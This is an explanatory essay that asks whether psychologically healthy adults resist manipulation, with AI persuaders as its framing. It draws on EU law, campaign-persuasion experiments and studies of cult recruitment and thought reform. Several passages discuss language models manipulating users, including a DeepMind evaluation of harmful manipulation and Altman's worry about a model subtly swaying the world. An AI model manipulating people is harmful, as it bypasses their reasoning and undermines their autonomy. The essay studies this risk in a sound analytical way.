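# Can psychologically healthy adults resist manipulation by superhuman AI persuaders?

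## The belief that healthy adults resist manipulation, and how to test it

The resistance assumption is the belief that psychologically healthy adults resist manipulation, so that only a vulnerable minority is at risk. People who hold it usually mean a minority made vulnerable by mental illness, age, isolation, a personal crisis or low ability. The belief is much older than artificial intelligence (AI). It shapes how people talk about advertising, propaganda, confidence tricks and cults, and it is established in consumer law. It matters more now that hundreds of millions of people hold private conversations with large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to produce language, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If the assumption is right, a government or company can deal with most of the danger by finding and protecting vulnerable people, but if it is wrong, that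 policy leaves most of the people at risk unprotected.

Much may depend on how strong the persuader is. A superhuman persuader is a system that moves people more than the best human persuaders do, but the term is vague unless the task is specified. A system could be better than any canvasser at changing opinions on a tax but poor at selling insurance. On 25 October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, forecast in a post that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, in which he also warned of "some very strange outcomes". The technology news site The Decoder declared the forecast correct in *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025). Researchers have reported AI beating expert human persuaders on particular tasks, but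 Altman named neither a task nor a measure, so a general verdict is hard to check.

### Three versions of the assumption

People who call healthy adults resistant to manipulation seldom say how resistant they mean. The strongest claim is immunity, meaning that no healthy adult is ever manipulated. One well-documented counterexample would disprove it. Few people would defend this claim explicitly, but it seems to underlie the common remark "I would never fall for that".

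A more careful claim is that manipulators sometimes succeed with healthy adults, but much less often than with vulnerable people. Single cases cannot settle whether this is true, because that requires comparing how often the same persuader succeeds with each group.

The third claim, quick recovery, is that healthy adults can fall for manipulation but soon correct themselves once the persuader has gone or the facts come out. Only a study that returns to the same people weeks or months later can test this. Evidence against one claim may also leave another unrefuted. For example, a persuader might win over many healthy adults for an afternoon but hardly any for a year, which would count against immunity but support quick recovery.

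### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. These definitions stay close to those in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). The paper separates persuasion from coercion, which works by threats and other irresistible incentives. It then divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception is one form of manipulation, but not the only one. For example, a person who plays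 on a friend's guilt may get what they want without creating any false beliefs.

In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) define persuasion partly by the target's ability, in principle, to resist it. Under that definition, healthy adults can always resist persuasion, so the open question is how many do, and against which persuaders.

The line between fair and unfair persuasion is also hard to draw. Jones and Bergen give the example of a speaker who uses only true facts but selects them to support one side. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites sound research on exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. An adult who changes her mind because someone showed her good evidence has not failed to resist manipulation, yet she counts as "moved" in experimental data. In the Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating Language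 Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies with 10,101 participants. They called their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because both honest and manipulative moves can shift beliefs. They counted manipulative cues separately and found that the number of cues did not consistently predict the model's success. A measure of persuasion is therefore indirect evidence about manipulation, unless the persuader lied or hid its purpose.

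### Law and company policy

The assumption is clearest in European consumer law. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a court judges a suspected misleading practice by how it would affect the "average consumer". The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which borrow the idea, describe this consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A separate rule in the directive covers practices likely to distort the behaviour only of an identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. If the trader could have foreseen this, the court considers how the practice would affect an average member of that group.

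Credulity differs from the other traits in that list because a doctor can establish someone's age or illness before any seller appears, while credulity is little more than a readiness to believe what sellers claim. If people are classed as vulnerable because they fell for something, the assumption that healthy adults resist manipulation can't be refuted. The law also doesn't require anyone to show what percentage of consumers a practice misled. As the European Commission points out, the average-consumer test is not statistical, and courts use their own judgment about the typical reaction.

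In *Compass Banca*, a 2024 case about a bank that offered customers loans and insurance together, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that even the average consumer, who is reasonably well-informed, may decide under the influence of cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment. But the risk of such a bias does not always amount to a material distortion of behaviour, according to the summary by the legal database IPPT, in *CJEU* (2025). Luzak (2025), in *European “consumer” notion*, welcomed the court's reminder that a practice is not prohibited if it would mislead only "a very credulous or naïve consumer". Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call the ruling a cautious update, which seems right.

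The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes a similar distinction. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans exclude lawful persuasion and apply only to systems that have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

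The European Commission tells authorities enforcing the ban on manipulative techniques to ask whether a technique would appreciably impair the decisions of an "average" individual in the targeted group. If a system tailors its manipulation to each person, the average individual is a poor guide, so authorities may consider specific individuals instead. The Commission also reads the Act as covering people who notice the attempt to influence them but cannot resist it. The Act therefore fits the idea of relative resistance better than immunity, since it protects everyone from certain techniques and gives listed groups further protection from exploitation.

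The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that vulnerabilities not on that list fall outside Article 5(1)(b), although Article 5(1)(a) may cover their exploitation. On this reading, a lonely or recently bereaved adult who is not old, disabled or poor would have to rely on the general ban in Article 5(1)(a).

Both bans, in points (a) and (b) of Article 5, remain as EU legislators first adopted them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, added two prohibitions to the article, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. In the consultation behind the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most member states present saw no need to change the list of banned practices, largely because they had little experience with it.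 The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them have applied only since 2 August 2026. The Commission thinks the most harmful self-help chatbots and AI companions may already fall under the two bans, but there is no enforcement record yet to show how authorities treat a healthy adult who complains.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who had grown attached to the old model protested. TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* (2025) quotes Altman's response, in which he wrote that most users "can keep a clear line between reality and fiction or role ...", but "a small percentage cannot". He didn't give the percentage, but ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users at the time, so 1%, for illustration, would have been more than seven million people. His remark also covers only the failure to tell what is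 real, and a user who never confuses role-play with reality might still take bad advice about a pension.

By October 2025, OpenAI was preparing to loosen restrictions it had introduced to protect users in distress. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* (2025) reproduces a post in which Sam Altman wrote that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less enjoyable for "many users who had no mental health problems". In an interview that month with the economist Tyler Cowen, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman restated the company's principle as "treat adults of sound mind like adults" and estimated that ninety-nine point something per cent of adults cope with delusional role-play. He said he was more worried about another possibility he could imagine, that a model talking to the whole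 world might subtly convince it of something without anyone intending it. He recalled being told never to believe "that propaganda doesn't work on you". Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade. Neither man offered data, and Altman's worry is in tension with his company's principle.

### Confidence in one's own resistance

The assumption seems obvious, perhaps in part because people judge themselves differently from everyone else. In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the third-person effect, the tendency to think that the media influence others more than oneself. If everyone judged accurately, the average ratings of influence on oneself and on others would be about equal across a large sample, because each person is one of somebody else's "others". They are not, so at least some people must be misjudging the media's influence on themselves or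 on others.

Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, studied how this confidence affects people's defences. They trained participants to distinguish advertisements that cite a genuine authority from those that use authority illegitimately. The training made the illegitimate advertisements less persuasive, and in a second study the benefit lasted over time and extended to new advertisements. In a third study, resistance was greatest when the researchers first dispelled participants' belief in their own invulnerability by showing them that a deceptive advertisement had just fooled them.

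The findings suggest that confidence in one's own resistance makes it harder to resist, which weakens such confidence as evidence of resistance. But they also show that ordinary adults can learn to resist better, which supports the assumption, or at least a modest form of it. The third-person effect does not by itself show that people are easy to manipulate. The gap between the two ratings could arise because people overrate the effect on others, in which case they may be roughly right about themselves. The effect does justify setting aside anyone's assurance that they personally would not fall for something.

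### A test that relies on counts

A better test starts with everyone a persuader reached, not just the victims. It records how many people were reached and who they were, then measures what share of them were swayed, by how much and for how long, compared with a control group of similar people whom the persuader did not reach. It also compares how common the trait in question is among those who were swayed with its base rate, meaning how common it is among everyone reached.

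Discussions most often leave out the base rate. Suppose that 30% of a fraudster's victims live alone. If 30% of all the people the fraudster telephoned live alone, then living alone made no difference. If only 10% do, the same 30% figure means that people who live alone were almost four times as likely to fall for the call as the rest. Doctors' reports have a related weakness, since doctors see the people who came to harm but not the thousands who had the same kinds of conversations and were unharmed.

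An illustration with invented numbers shows why the strength of the persuader belongs in the test as well. Imagine that one can score everybody's resistance to persuasion on a single scale, and that the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Healthy people make up 95% of the population. The other 5% are vulnerable: their average score is 1.5 standard deviations lower, with the same spread. A persuader wins everyone whose resistance falls below some threshold, and a stronger persuader has a higher threshold. If the threshold lies *t* standard deviations below the healthy average, the share of the population won is

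0.95 × Φ(−*t*) + 0.05 × Φ(1.5 − *t*)

where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The first term counts the healthy people won and the second the vulnerable.

| Persuader's threshold, in standard deviations below the healthy average | Healthy people won | Vulnerable people won | Everyone won | Vulnerable people as a share of those won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
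| 3 (weak) | 0.13% | 6.7% | 0.46% | 72% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 31% | 3.7% | 42% |
| 1 (strong) | 16% | 69% | 18.5% | 19% |

Against the weak persuader, more than 99.8% of healthy people hold out, and nearly three-quarters of the victims come from the vulnerable 5% of the population. An observer who had seen only this case would conclude that healthy adults resist manipulation. Yet the same healthy people make up four-fifths of the strong persuader's victims. From the top row to the bottom one, the number of vulnerable victims rises about tenfold and the number of healthy victims more than a hundredfold. Vulnerable people are at greater risk in every row, at roughly 50 times the healthy rate against the weak persuader and a little over four times against the strong one. But the conclusion that people draw from this, that only the vulnerable need protection, is false by the second row. Epidemiologists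 know this pattern from Geoffrey Rose, who pointed out in the 1980s that many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk.

So evidence that people resist weak persuaders, such as the finding that election campaigns barely move voters, cannot by itself show how the same people would fare against a stronger one. The illustration is not evidence that a persuader as strong as the one in the bottom row exists or ever will.

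The pattern remains if the invented gap between the two groups is 3 standard deviations instead of 1.5. The vulnerable then make up 95% of the weak persuader's victims but still only about a quarter of the strong one's. One result doesn't depend on assuming a bell curve. If 5% of the people reached are vulnerable, any persuader who wins over more than 10% of everyone reached must win over more healthy people than vulnerable ones, because there are too few vulnerable people to make up half of those won over.

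The rest depends on three assumptions. The first, that resistance has a single dimension, is surely too simple, since someone who scoffs at political advertising may be defenceless against a romance fraud, and people who are easily persuaded on one subject may not be on another. The assumption of a normal distribution matters most at the extremes. If healthy people's resistance never fell below some minimum, persuaders too weak to overcome that minimum would persuade none of them, and the first persuader strong enough to do so would come as a surprise.

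Equal exposure is the assumption most often violated in real cases, because fraudsters choose their targets and lonely people may spend more time with chatbots. Suppose the strong persuader reaches every vulnerable person but only one healthy person in ten. Vulnerable people then make up 70% of those it wins over, almost the same proportion as for the weak persuader, which reached everybody. The two lists of victims would look similar, even though the strong persuader won over 16% of the healthy people it reached and the weak one only about one in 740.

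## Election campaigns and advertising before AI

Election campaigns provide the strongest evidence that ordinary adults are hard to persuade. Campaigns spend enormous sums and hire professionals, and some work with researchers to choose at random which voters to contact. The researchers know how many people the campaign reached, and they can measure how many it won over by using the other voters as a control group. In American general elections, campaigns win over almost no one.

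### Epistemic vigilance

Some psychologists would have expected this. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that humans have mental mechanisms that guard against being misinformed by others. People depend on what others tell them, but a speaker often does best by saying whatever produces the effect she wants, true or not. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening no longer benefited them. Because people still listen to one another, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners calibrate their trust well enough to benefit on average.

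People exercise this vigilance by assessing both the content of a claim and whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. To understand a claim, a listener has to recall related beliefs, and she may then notice that the claim contradicts them. If she hears that a man she took for a doctor is only 22, she must doubt either the speaker or her belief that the man is a doctor. Sperber and colleagues compare this vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but also watch where everyone is going, mostly without being aware of it.

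The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues argued that people believe first and doubt afterwards. They showed participants sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When they distracted participants during the signal, the participants tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody has a reason to care that a Monishna is not a star. When other researchers used sentences that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

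One weakness of vigilance is that people are poor at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even when they have been trained to do so or the liar is three years old. They have to rely on what they know about the speaker and the subject.

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and one of Sperber's co-authors, applied the theory to mass persuasion in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He thinks people check claims against their existing beliefs and the source's record, and so reject good information more often than they accept bad information. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, he rejects the idea that humans started out gullible and gradually became sceptical. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to help them find something. If our ancestors were similarly distrustful, then humans evolved to be more open,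 and could do so safely because they could check what they heard.

Vaccination is one of his examples of good information that people reject. He says a few per cent of people in every society firmly oppose it, though their stated reasons vary from autism to sterility. He concludes that people feel uneasy about vaccines first and find reasons afterwards. It is hard to establish whether people reject good information more often than they accept bad information, because that would require counting all the good and bad information they meet. The evolutionary argument also shows only that people benefit from listening on average, so listening could still harm them in many individual cases.

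### Campaign contact

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined the results of 40 field experiments on letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertisements from American campaigns. Its best estimate was that contact in the last two months before a general election persuaded about one voter in 800. The highest estimate the evidence could support was one in 175.

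The existing studies of personal contact were imprecise, so Kalla and Broockman added nine of their own with Working America, an organisation that canvasses door to door. The organisation first recruited voters by post for online surveys on many subjects, which kept the surveys separate from the canvass. Canvassers then knocked on these voters' doors and followed either a persuasive script or a placebo script, so the researchers could compare people who had all answered the door. In the persuasive version, the canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter and then talked about the candidates' records on it. Later surveys measured support for the candidates.

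Kalla and Broockman combined the new studies with the old and estimated that personal contact in the last two months of a campaign shifted votes by 0.58 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66. The true effect could be zero, or as much as one vote for every 60 people contacted.

The canvassers were competent. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points, as measured a week later. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 3 to 20 points, but it is nearly three times the average for other experiments in primaries. Campaigns also had clear effects on ballot measures, where voters decide on a proposal instead of a candidate.

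Early campaign contact could also persuade voters in general elections, but the effect did not last. Kalla and Broockman found four studies that tracked it over time.

| Type of contact | Early contact, measured soon after (pp) | Early contact, measured later (pp) | Contact close to the election (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television advertisements, Rick Perry's campaign for governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
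| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, special state legislative election | 5.8 | 1.9 | not measured |

Only the figures in the first column differ reliably from zero. Kalla and Broockman attribute the pattern to how much information voters already have. Near a general election, voters know each candidate's party and have heard arguments from both sides for weeks. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters who know little else about them have less information to weigh against what a canvasser tells them.

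### Advertising and different kinds of voters

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments with 34,000 Americans. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day, they showed a new sample of people either one or two campaign advertisements or a placebo advertisement for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinions of the candidate it targeted by 0.05 points on a five-point scale in the direction its makers wanted, as if one viewer in twenty had moved by one point and the rest had not moved. Voting intentions shifted by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

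The weekly results varied no more than expected by chance, but a single experiment could have given a very different impression. According to the paper's *Errata*, the most successful advertisement moved opinions by 0.43 points, almost nine times the average.

Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, and so did people inside and outside the battleground states. However, when Coppock and colleagues broke the results down by advertisement, party and type of state, they estimated that the true effects on opinions of the candidates had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points. That is small on a five-point scale but three times the average effect, so although no group moved far, some may have moved several times as far as others.

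Changes in survey answers might not match changes in votes. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) avoided this problem by randomising digital advertisements and measuring the Democratic vote share in each precinct. The advertisements were shown more than 1.1 million times, and the effect was again small.

### Parallel persuasion

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) compared more kinds of people, using experiments in which only some participants received facts or arguments about a policy. People moved towards the argument they received by about the same amount whether they were young or old, better or less well educated, Democrats or Republicans, black or white, men or women. Opposing groups started far apart and remained far apart because both moved in the same direction. A newspaper opinion piece or a video typically moves people by about 5 percentage points, and between a third and a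 half of that effect remains ten days later.

In one experiment, participants read a *Wall Street Journal* article by Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, in favour of a flat income tax. Among 860 people recruited through an online labour market, Republicans moved 1.13 points towards the flat tax on a seven-point scale and Democrats moved 0.54, a statistically significant difference. Among 518 people who worked in or around policymaking, Republicans moved 0.52 points in the same direction and Democrats moved 0.29. Professional knowledge may have roughly halved the effect, although the two samples also differed in other ways.

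The pattern does not hold for messages about which groups support a policy. Learning that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually raises support among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats.

### What small and similar effects imply

The small average effects support the assumption that healthy adults can resist manipulation. But the effects were similar across groups, which counts against the idea that only a vulnerable minority is at risk.

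A small average effect does not rule out such a minority. If 95% of viewers did not move at all and the other 5% moved by 14 pp, the average would be 0.7 pp, which is what Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found for voting intentions. Only a comparison between groups can show whether such a minority exists. If old age or poor education made people easy to persuade about policy, those groups should have moved much further than the rest in Coppock's results, but they did not.

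However, these comparisons did not cover mental illness, isolation or personal crisis. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck also left out personality and interest in politics, because they had spent their budget on many short surveys instead of a few long ones. People in serious distress may also be less likely to join a survey panel. The surveys could therefore have missed a small, very persuadable group.

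Campaigns have occasionally found persuadable groups, but these were not vulnerable in the usual sense. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an organisation that supported abortion rights surveyed voters and wrote only to those who agreed with it. Many of them did not know that the Republican senator did not consistently support abortion rights. The letters persuaded rationally, by correcting this mistake, and shifted votes by about 4 percentage points.

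Working America found persuadable voters by running experiments early in the 2016 campaign and seeing who responded. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report in *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*, a brief for campaigners, that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing targets by polling, experience and intuition. Such results are rare enough that some may be flukes. But if they are real, even professionals cannot easily tell in advance who will be persuadable, which is a problem for a policy that relies on identifying vulnerable people in order to protect them.

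The fading effects fit the idea that healthy adults recover quickly, at least in general elections. They do not show that anyone noticed and corrected a mistake, since people also forget good arguments.

### Weak persuaders or strong minds

The main objection to taking comfort from this evidence is that campaigns may be weak persuaders. An advertisement is short and cannot answer questions, and a canvasser usually gets only one conversation with a voter. The voter has also heard from the other side and knows that both sides want her vote.

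Part of the objection fails because canvassers speak to people face to face and let them choose the issue, yet they achieve almost nothing near a general election. Replies from the opposing campaign can't explain this by cancelling out the canvassers' effect, because that campaign did not know which voters were in the control group and so could not have aimed its replies only at the others. Most of the voters had received no other persuasive visit, so they weren't just tired of canvassers. Sending someone who resembles the voter doesn't seem to help either. *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations*, which combines eight experiments, reports no consistent benefit from matching the two people by traits such as gender.

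The rest of the objection stands, and the Philadelphia result is the best evidence for it. There is no reason to think Philadelphia's voters had weaker minds than Ohio's, but they had less information, and the same organisation moved them by about 11 percentage points. Advertising shows a similar pattern. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* reports that Vavreck and two co-authors, using data from 2000 to 2018, found effects that were larger in less prominent races than in presidential ones, but still small. Near a general election, then, much of a voter's defence seems to consist of party loyalty and weeks of news coverage. Party loyalty can block good arguments as well as bad ones, and neither defence would help much against a persuader on an unfamiliar subject.

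The experiments also measured the effect of one more message, not of a whole campaign. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck acknowledge that effects this small could matter a great deal if they added up over hundreds of advertisements.

Mercier would probably reply that a stronger persuader still has to pass the same checks. He told Wiblin that good arguments produce the most dramatic changes of mind. In laboratory studies, people who are sure of a wrong answer to a trick question in logic or mathematics give it up quite easily once someone demonstrates the right one. On this view, Philadelphia's voters were sensible to listen to someone who knew more about the candidates, and a persuader who wins by giving better arguments has not overcome anyone's vigilance. Silencing the opposition would not be enough either. Mercier says that in the Second World War, the German government could no longer get Germans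 to believe its propaganda, so it tried to discredit the BBC instead.

This reply is convincing where listeners can check the argument, as they can with a logic puzzle, but they can check few political claims this way. Mercier himself says that when a news story is broadly plausible, people decide whether to believe it mainly by its source. A false claim could therefore pass both checks if it fitted what the listener already believed and came from someone she trusted. Campaign experiments provide little evidence about such cases, because voters can usually tell that an advertisement or a canvasser is after their vote.

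Sperber and colleagues also point out that a skilled speaker can use a listener's vigilance to persuade her. She may accept a conclusion she would reject as a bare assertion once the speaker reminds her of beliefs she already holds that support it. A canvasser has a script and one doorstep conversation in which to find those beliefs, whereas an AI system can keep looking for as long as a voter keeps replying.

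## Recruitment and control in cults

A cult may have a whole weekend to persuade a guest and years to persuade a member, whereas a canvasser gets a few minutes with a voter. Cults also ask for far more than a vote, and converts have left careers, handed over savings and married strangers. The more precise term is "high-control group", meaning one that closely regulates its members' contacts, information, time and relationships. Sociologists often prefer "new religious movement", which also covers groups that control their members no more than an ordinary church does.

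Why people join and why they stay are separate questions. A newcomer decides while she still has friends, a job and other sources of opinion, but a member of ten years may have none of these outside the group. The evidence on joining is also better, because two researchers in the late 1970s followed entire groups of guests at recruitment workshops, including those who went home unconvinced.

### Workshop guests in London

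Both researchers studied the Unification Church, whose followers believed its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, was the Messiah. The press called them Moonies and accused the Church of brainwashing them. The British sociologist Eileen Barker became curious after meeting a member with a good history degree from Cambridge who had given up his prospects to hand out tracts and sell flowers in the street.

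Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that she needed about two years to start her study of the Unification Church on her own terms. She insisted on independent funding and on a complete list of British members, so that she could pick interviewees at random instead of meeting only those the leaders put forward. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also lived in the Church's centres for days or weeks at a time, and gave questionnaires to members and control groups. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* lists Barker's samples as 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend.

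Barker tracked more than a thousand people who attended residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90% did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator (1984), reviewing her book *The Making of a Moonie*, reported that 10% of guests joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later.

Nine in ten guests therefore resisted a weekend of lectures and constant friendly attention. They had agreed to come, so they were presumably more interested than the people who walked past the recruiters in the street. The Church's success rate among everyone it approached must have been far lower.

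But 4% is a lot, given what the Church asked of people. Campaign contact shortly before an American general election persuades about one voter in 800, whereas one workshop guest in 25 was working full time for the Church two years later. The comparison favors the Church, because campaigns cannot limit themselves to voters who volunteer for a weekend of lectures. Still, it suggests that a persuader with more time and closer contact can sometimes change a person much more.

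The converts might still have come mainly from a vulnerable minority. If 5% of guests were vulnerable, they could account for at most half of the initial converts, but they could account for everyone who remained after two years. A workshop run by an unusual religion may also attract more than its share of troubled people. Testing this explanation requires comparing joiners with non-joiners.

In her book, Barker compared converts with workshop guests who did not join and with a control group of similar people outside the movement. She looked in each group for the people one would expect to be easiest to sway, such as those with a psychiatric history, an unhappy childhood or an aimless life. Such people did come to workshops, but they tended not to join, or to join and soon leave. The lasting converts were mostly young, middle-class and well educated, and many had a strong sense of duty and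 no outlet for it. The Church needed people who could work long hours, so it may have discouraged guests who seemed unwell. Even if it did, the people it kept were not the ones one would expect if psychological health protected against manipulation.

### Guests who believed and went home

The American psychiatrist Marc Galanter found similar figures in the United States. He gave psychological tests to guests during a 21-day sequence of workshops. He reports in *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980) that 71% left after the first two days and 9% eventually joined. Those who stayed longer felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who left then.

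Some of those who continued dropped out later. Galanter found that they believed as much as the people who joined and felt just as close to the group, but that the joiners had weaker personal ties outside it.

According to Barker, he tested 104 guests, so only about nine people joined and about 21 dropped out late. A difference between groups that small could easily be due to chance. If it is real, about a fifth of the guests came to believe as much as the converts did but still went home, perhaps because of their ties to friends and family. Their resistance would then have depended on those ties as well as on their own judgment. That would make isolation a vulnerability, as the resistance assumption supposes. But isolation depends on someone's circumstances, and a healthy person can become isolated within weeks of moving to a new city.

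### Mental health before joining

The evidence on mental illness is more mixed. In *The "Moonies"* (1979), Galanter and his colleagues surveyed 237 Unification Church members, who scored below other people of their age and sex on general well-being and reported more distress before their conversion. The Charleston Gazette (1977) described a survey by Galanter and Peter Buckley of 119 randomly selected followers of another movement, the Divine Light Mission. It found that 38% had sought psychological help before joining and 9% had been hospitalized for emotional problems. The newspaper gave no base rate for other young Americans, though 9% is probably well above it. Still, about nine in ten followers had never been hospitalized for emotional problems.

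In *Religious Movements*, Barker (1986) reviewed the research and concluded that tests comparing converts with the general population had produced little evidence that joiners were abnormally weak. She cited Galanter's work in support, which seems a generous reading, since the members he studied scored below average on well-being. But a low well-being score is not an illness, and converts may exaggerate how unhappy they were before they joined. Barker observed that people's accounts of their conversions become more selective over time.

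Studies of former members find more psychological and social problems. Buxant and Saroglou (2007), in *Joining and leaving a new religious movement*, interviewed 20 people in Belgium who had left 13 different groups. These former members remembered having few friends, and less secure bonds with their parents than other Belgians did. The 16 who returned a questionnaire rated their well-being before joining at 101, compared with 119 for the general population, but their present well-being was about average. *Cult membership* (2017), which draws on interviews with 31 former members, reports a high prevalence of psychiatric disorders and an initial feeling of relief on joining.

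These samples are a poor guide to who joins. Buxant and Saroglou advertised partly on websites for victims of cults, which people with bad experiences are more likely to read. Six of their 20 participants had entered as children because their parents belonged, so no recruiter had tested their resistance. Participants had typically spent many years in a group and had left an average of eight years earlier, so some were rating their state of mind from decades before. Former members may also differ from current ones. Those in this study remembered less secure relationships with their mothers than 113 current members of such groups did.

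Clinical samples can also exaggerate how many members were mentally ill before they joined. As Psychiatric Times points out, mental health professionals are more likely to see the people these groups have harmed. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 former members were ill before joining. If 60% of those 100 later see a therapist, but only 15% of the other 900 do, therapists will see 60 people with an earlier illness and 135 without one. Nearly a third of the former members they see will have been ill before joining, about three times the true proportion.

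Samples of current members may instead understate bad experiences. Langone's *Research on destructive cults* notes that every member cooperated when Galanter gave out questionnaires at a meeting organised by the Church, but only 66% completed a later one sent by post. Langone suspects that committed members with bad experiences were reluctant to report them.

Psychologists also seem to assume that healthy adults can resist manipulation. In *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* (Tinelli, Destratis and colleagues, 2026), 232 Italian psychologists described members of abusive groups mainly as vulnerable, suggestible and in need of belonging. Nearly half had met people involved in such groups through their work. The psychologists may be describing their own patients accurately, but according to the paper, research does not support the idea that everyone who joins was already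 ill.

### Life transitions

According to Tinelli and colleagues, people join cults because they meet a warm, idealistic group during a difficult period. They may be between two stages of life, in conflict with their families or short of friends. A move, a bereavement or leaving home can put them in this position. Such events interrupt their routines and separate them from the people who would normally tell them that a new idea was foolish. Recruits may also have more free time than usual and bigger questions on their minds.

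Seven of Buxant and Saroglou's 20 participants described a misfortune shortly before they joined, such as a divorce, a bankruptcy or the deaths of both parents. Since these were adult troubles and only 14 participants had joined as adults or in their late teens, the proportion among people who chose to join was probably about half. The study did not measure how many other Belgians had suffered something similar in a period of the same length, so it does not show whether half is unusually high.

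The lack of comparison groups is a general weakness of this research. Barker complained in 1986 that few studies used control groups, and that a reader of the literature might wonder why all young adults weren't members. She cited a report that attributed joining to the search for a family, adolescent rebellion, idealism, dead-end jobs and five other motives, most of which would fit almost any 20-year-old. Transitions plausibly make people easier to recruit, and Galanter's result on outside ties is consistent with this, but nobody has established how much transitions raise the risk.

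If vulnerability to cult recruitment is a temporary state brought on by misfortune, a survey on any one day would find a small vulnerable minority, even though most healthy people would belong to it at some time in their lives. Suppose that 5% of adults are in this state in any given year, and that each year's 5% is a fresh random draw. Over 40 years, 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, of adults would be in it at least once. The true figure would be lower, because misfortunes tend to befall the same people repeatedly. A policy that protected a fixed list of vulnerable people would miss most of those who are vulnerable at some time in their lives.

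### Prisoners in China and Korea

The theory that groups can take over a healthy mind comes from prisons. After the Communists took power in China in 1949, they put foreigners and Chinese intellectuals through "thought reform", a programme of confession and re-education. During the Korean War of 1950–53, Chinese captors used a milder version on prisoners of war. The word "brainwashing" first appeared in the American press in 1950, and many people feared that the Chinese had found a way to replace a person's beliefs at will.

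*Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) draws on the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's interviews in Hong Kong with 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through thought reform. The Westerners had been in prison, where cellmates denounced them for hours and interrogators kept them awake until they confessed to spying. Lifton identified eight features of the environment. The first, "milieu control", meant controlling everything the prisoner could hear, read and say, and eventually his private thoughts. Others included compulsory confession and a vocabulary of stock phrases that cut arguments short.

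Most of the Westerners confessed to something, but few remained convinced Communists after their release. Many were confused or felt guilty for months. Lifton's sample probably understates the programme's success, because Chinese intellectuals who were fully convinced had little reason to move to Hong Kong.

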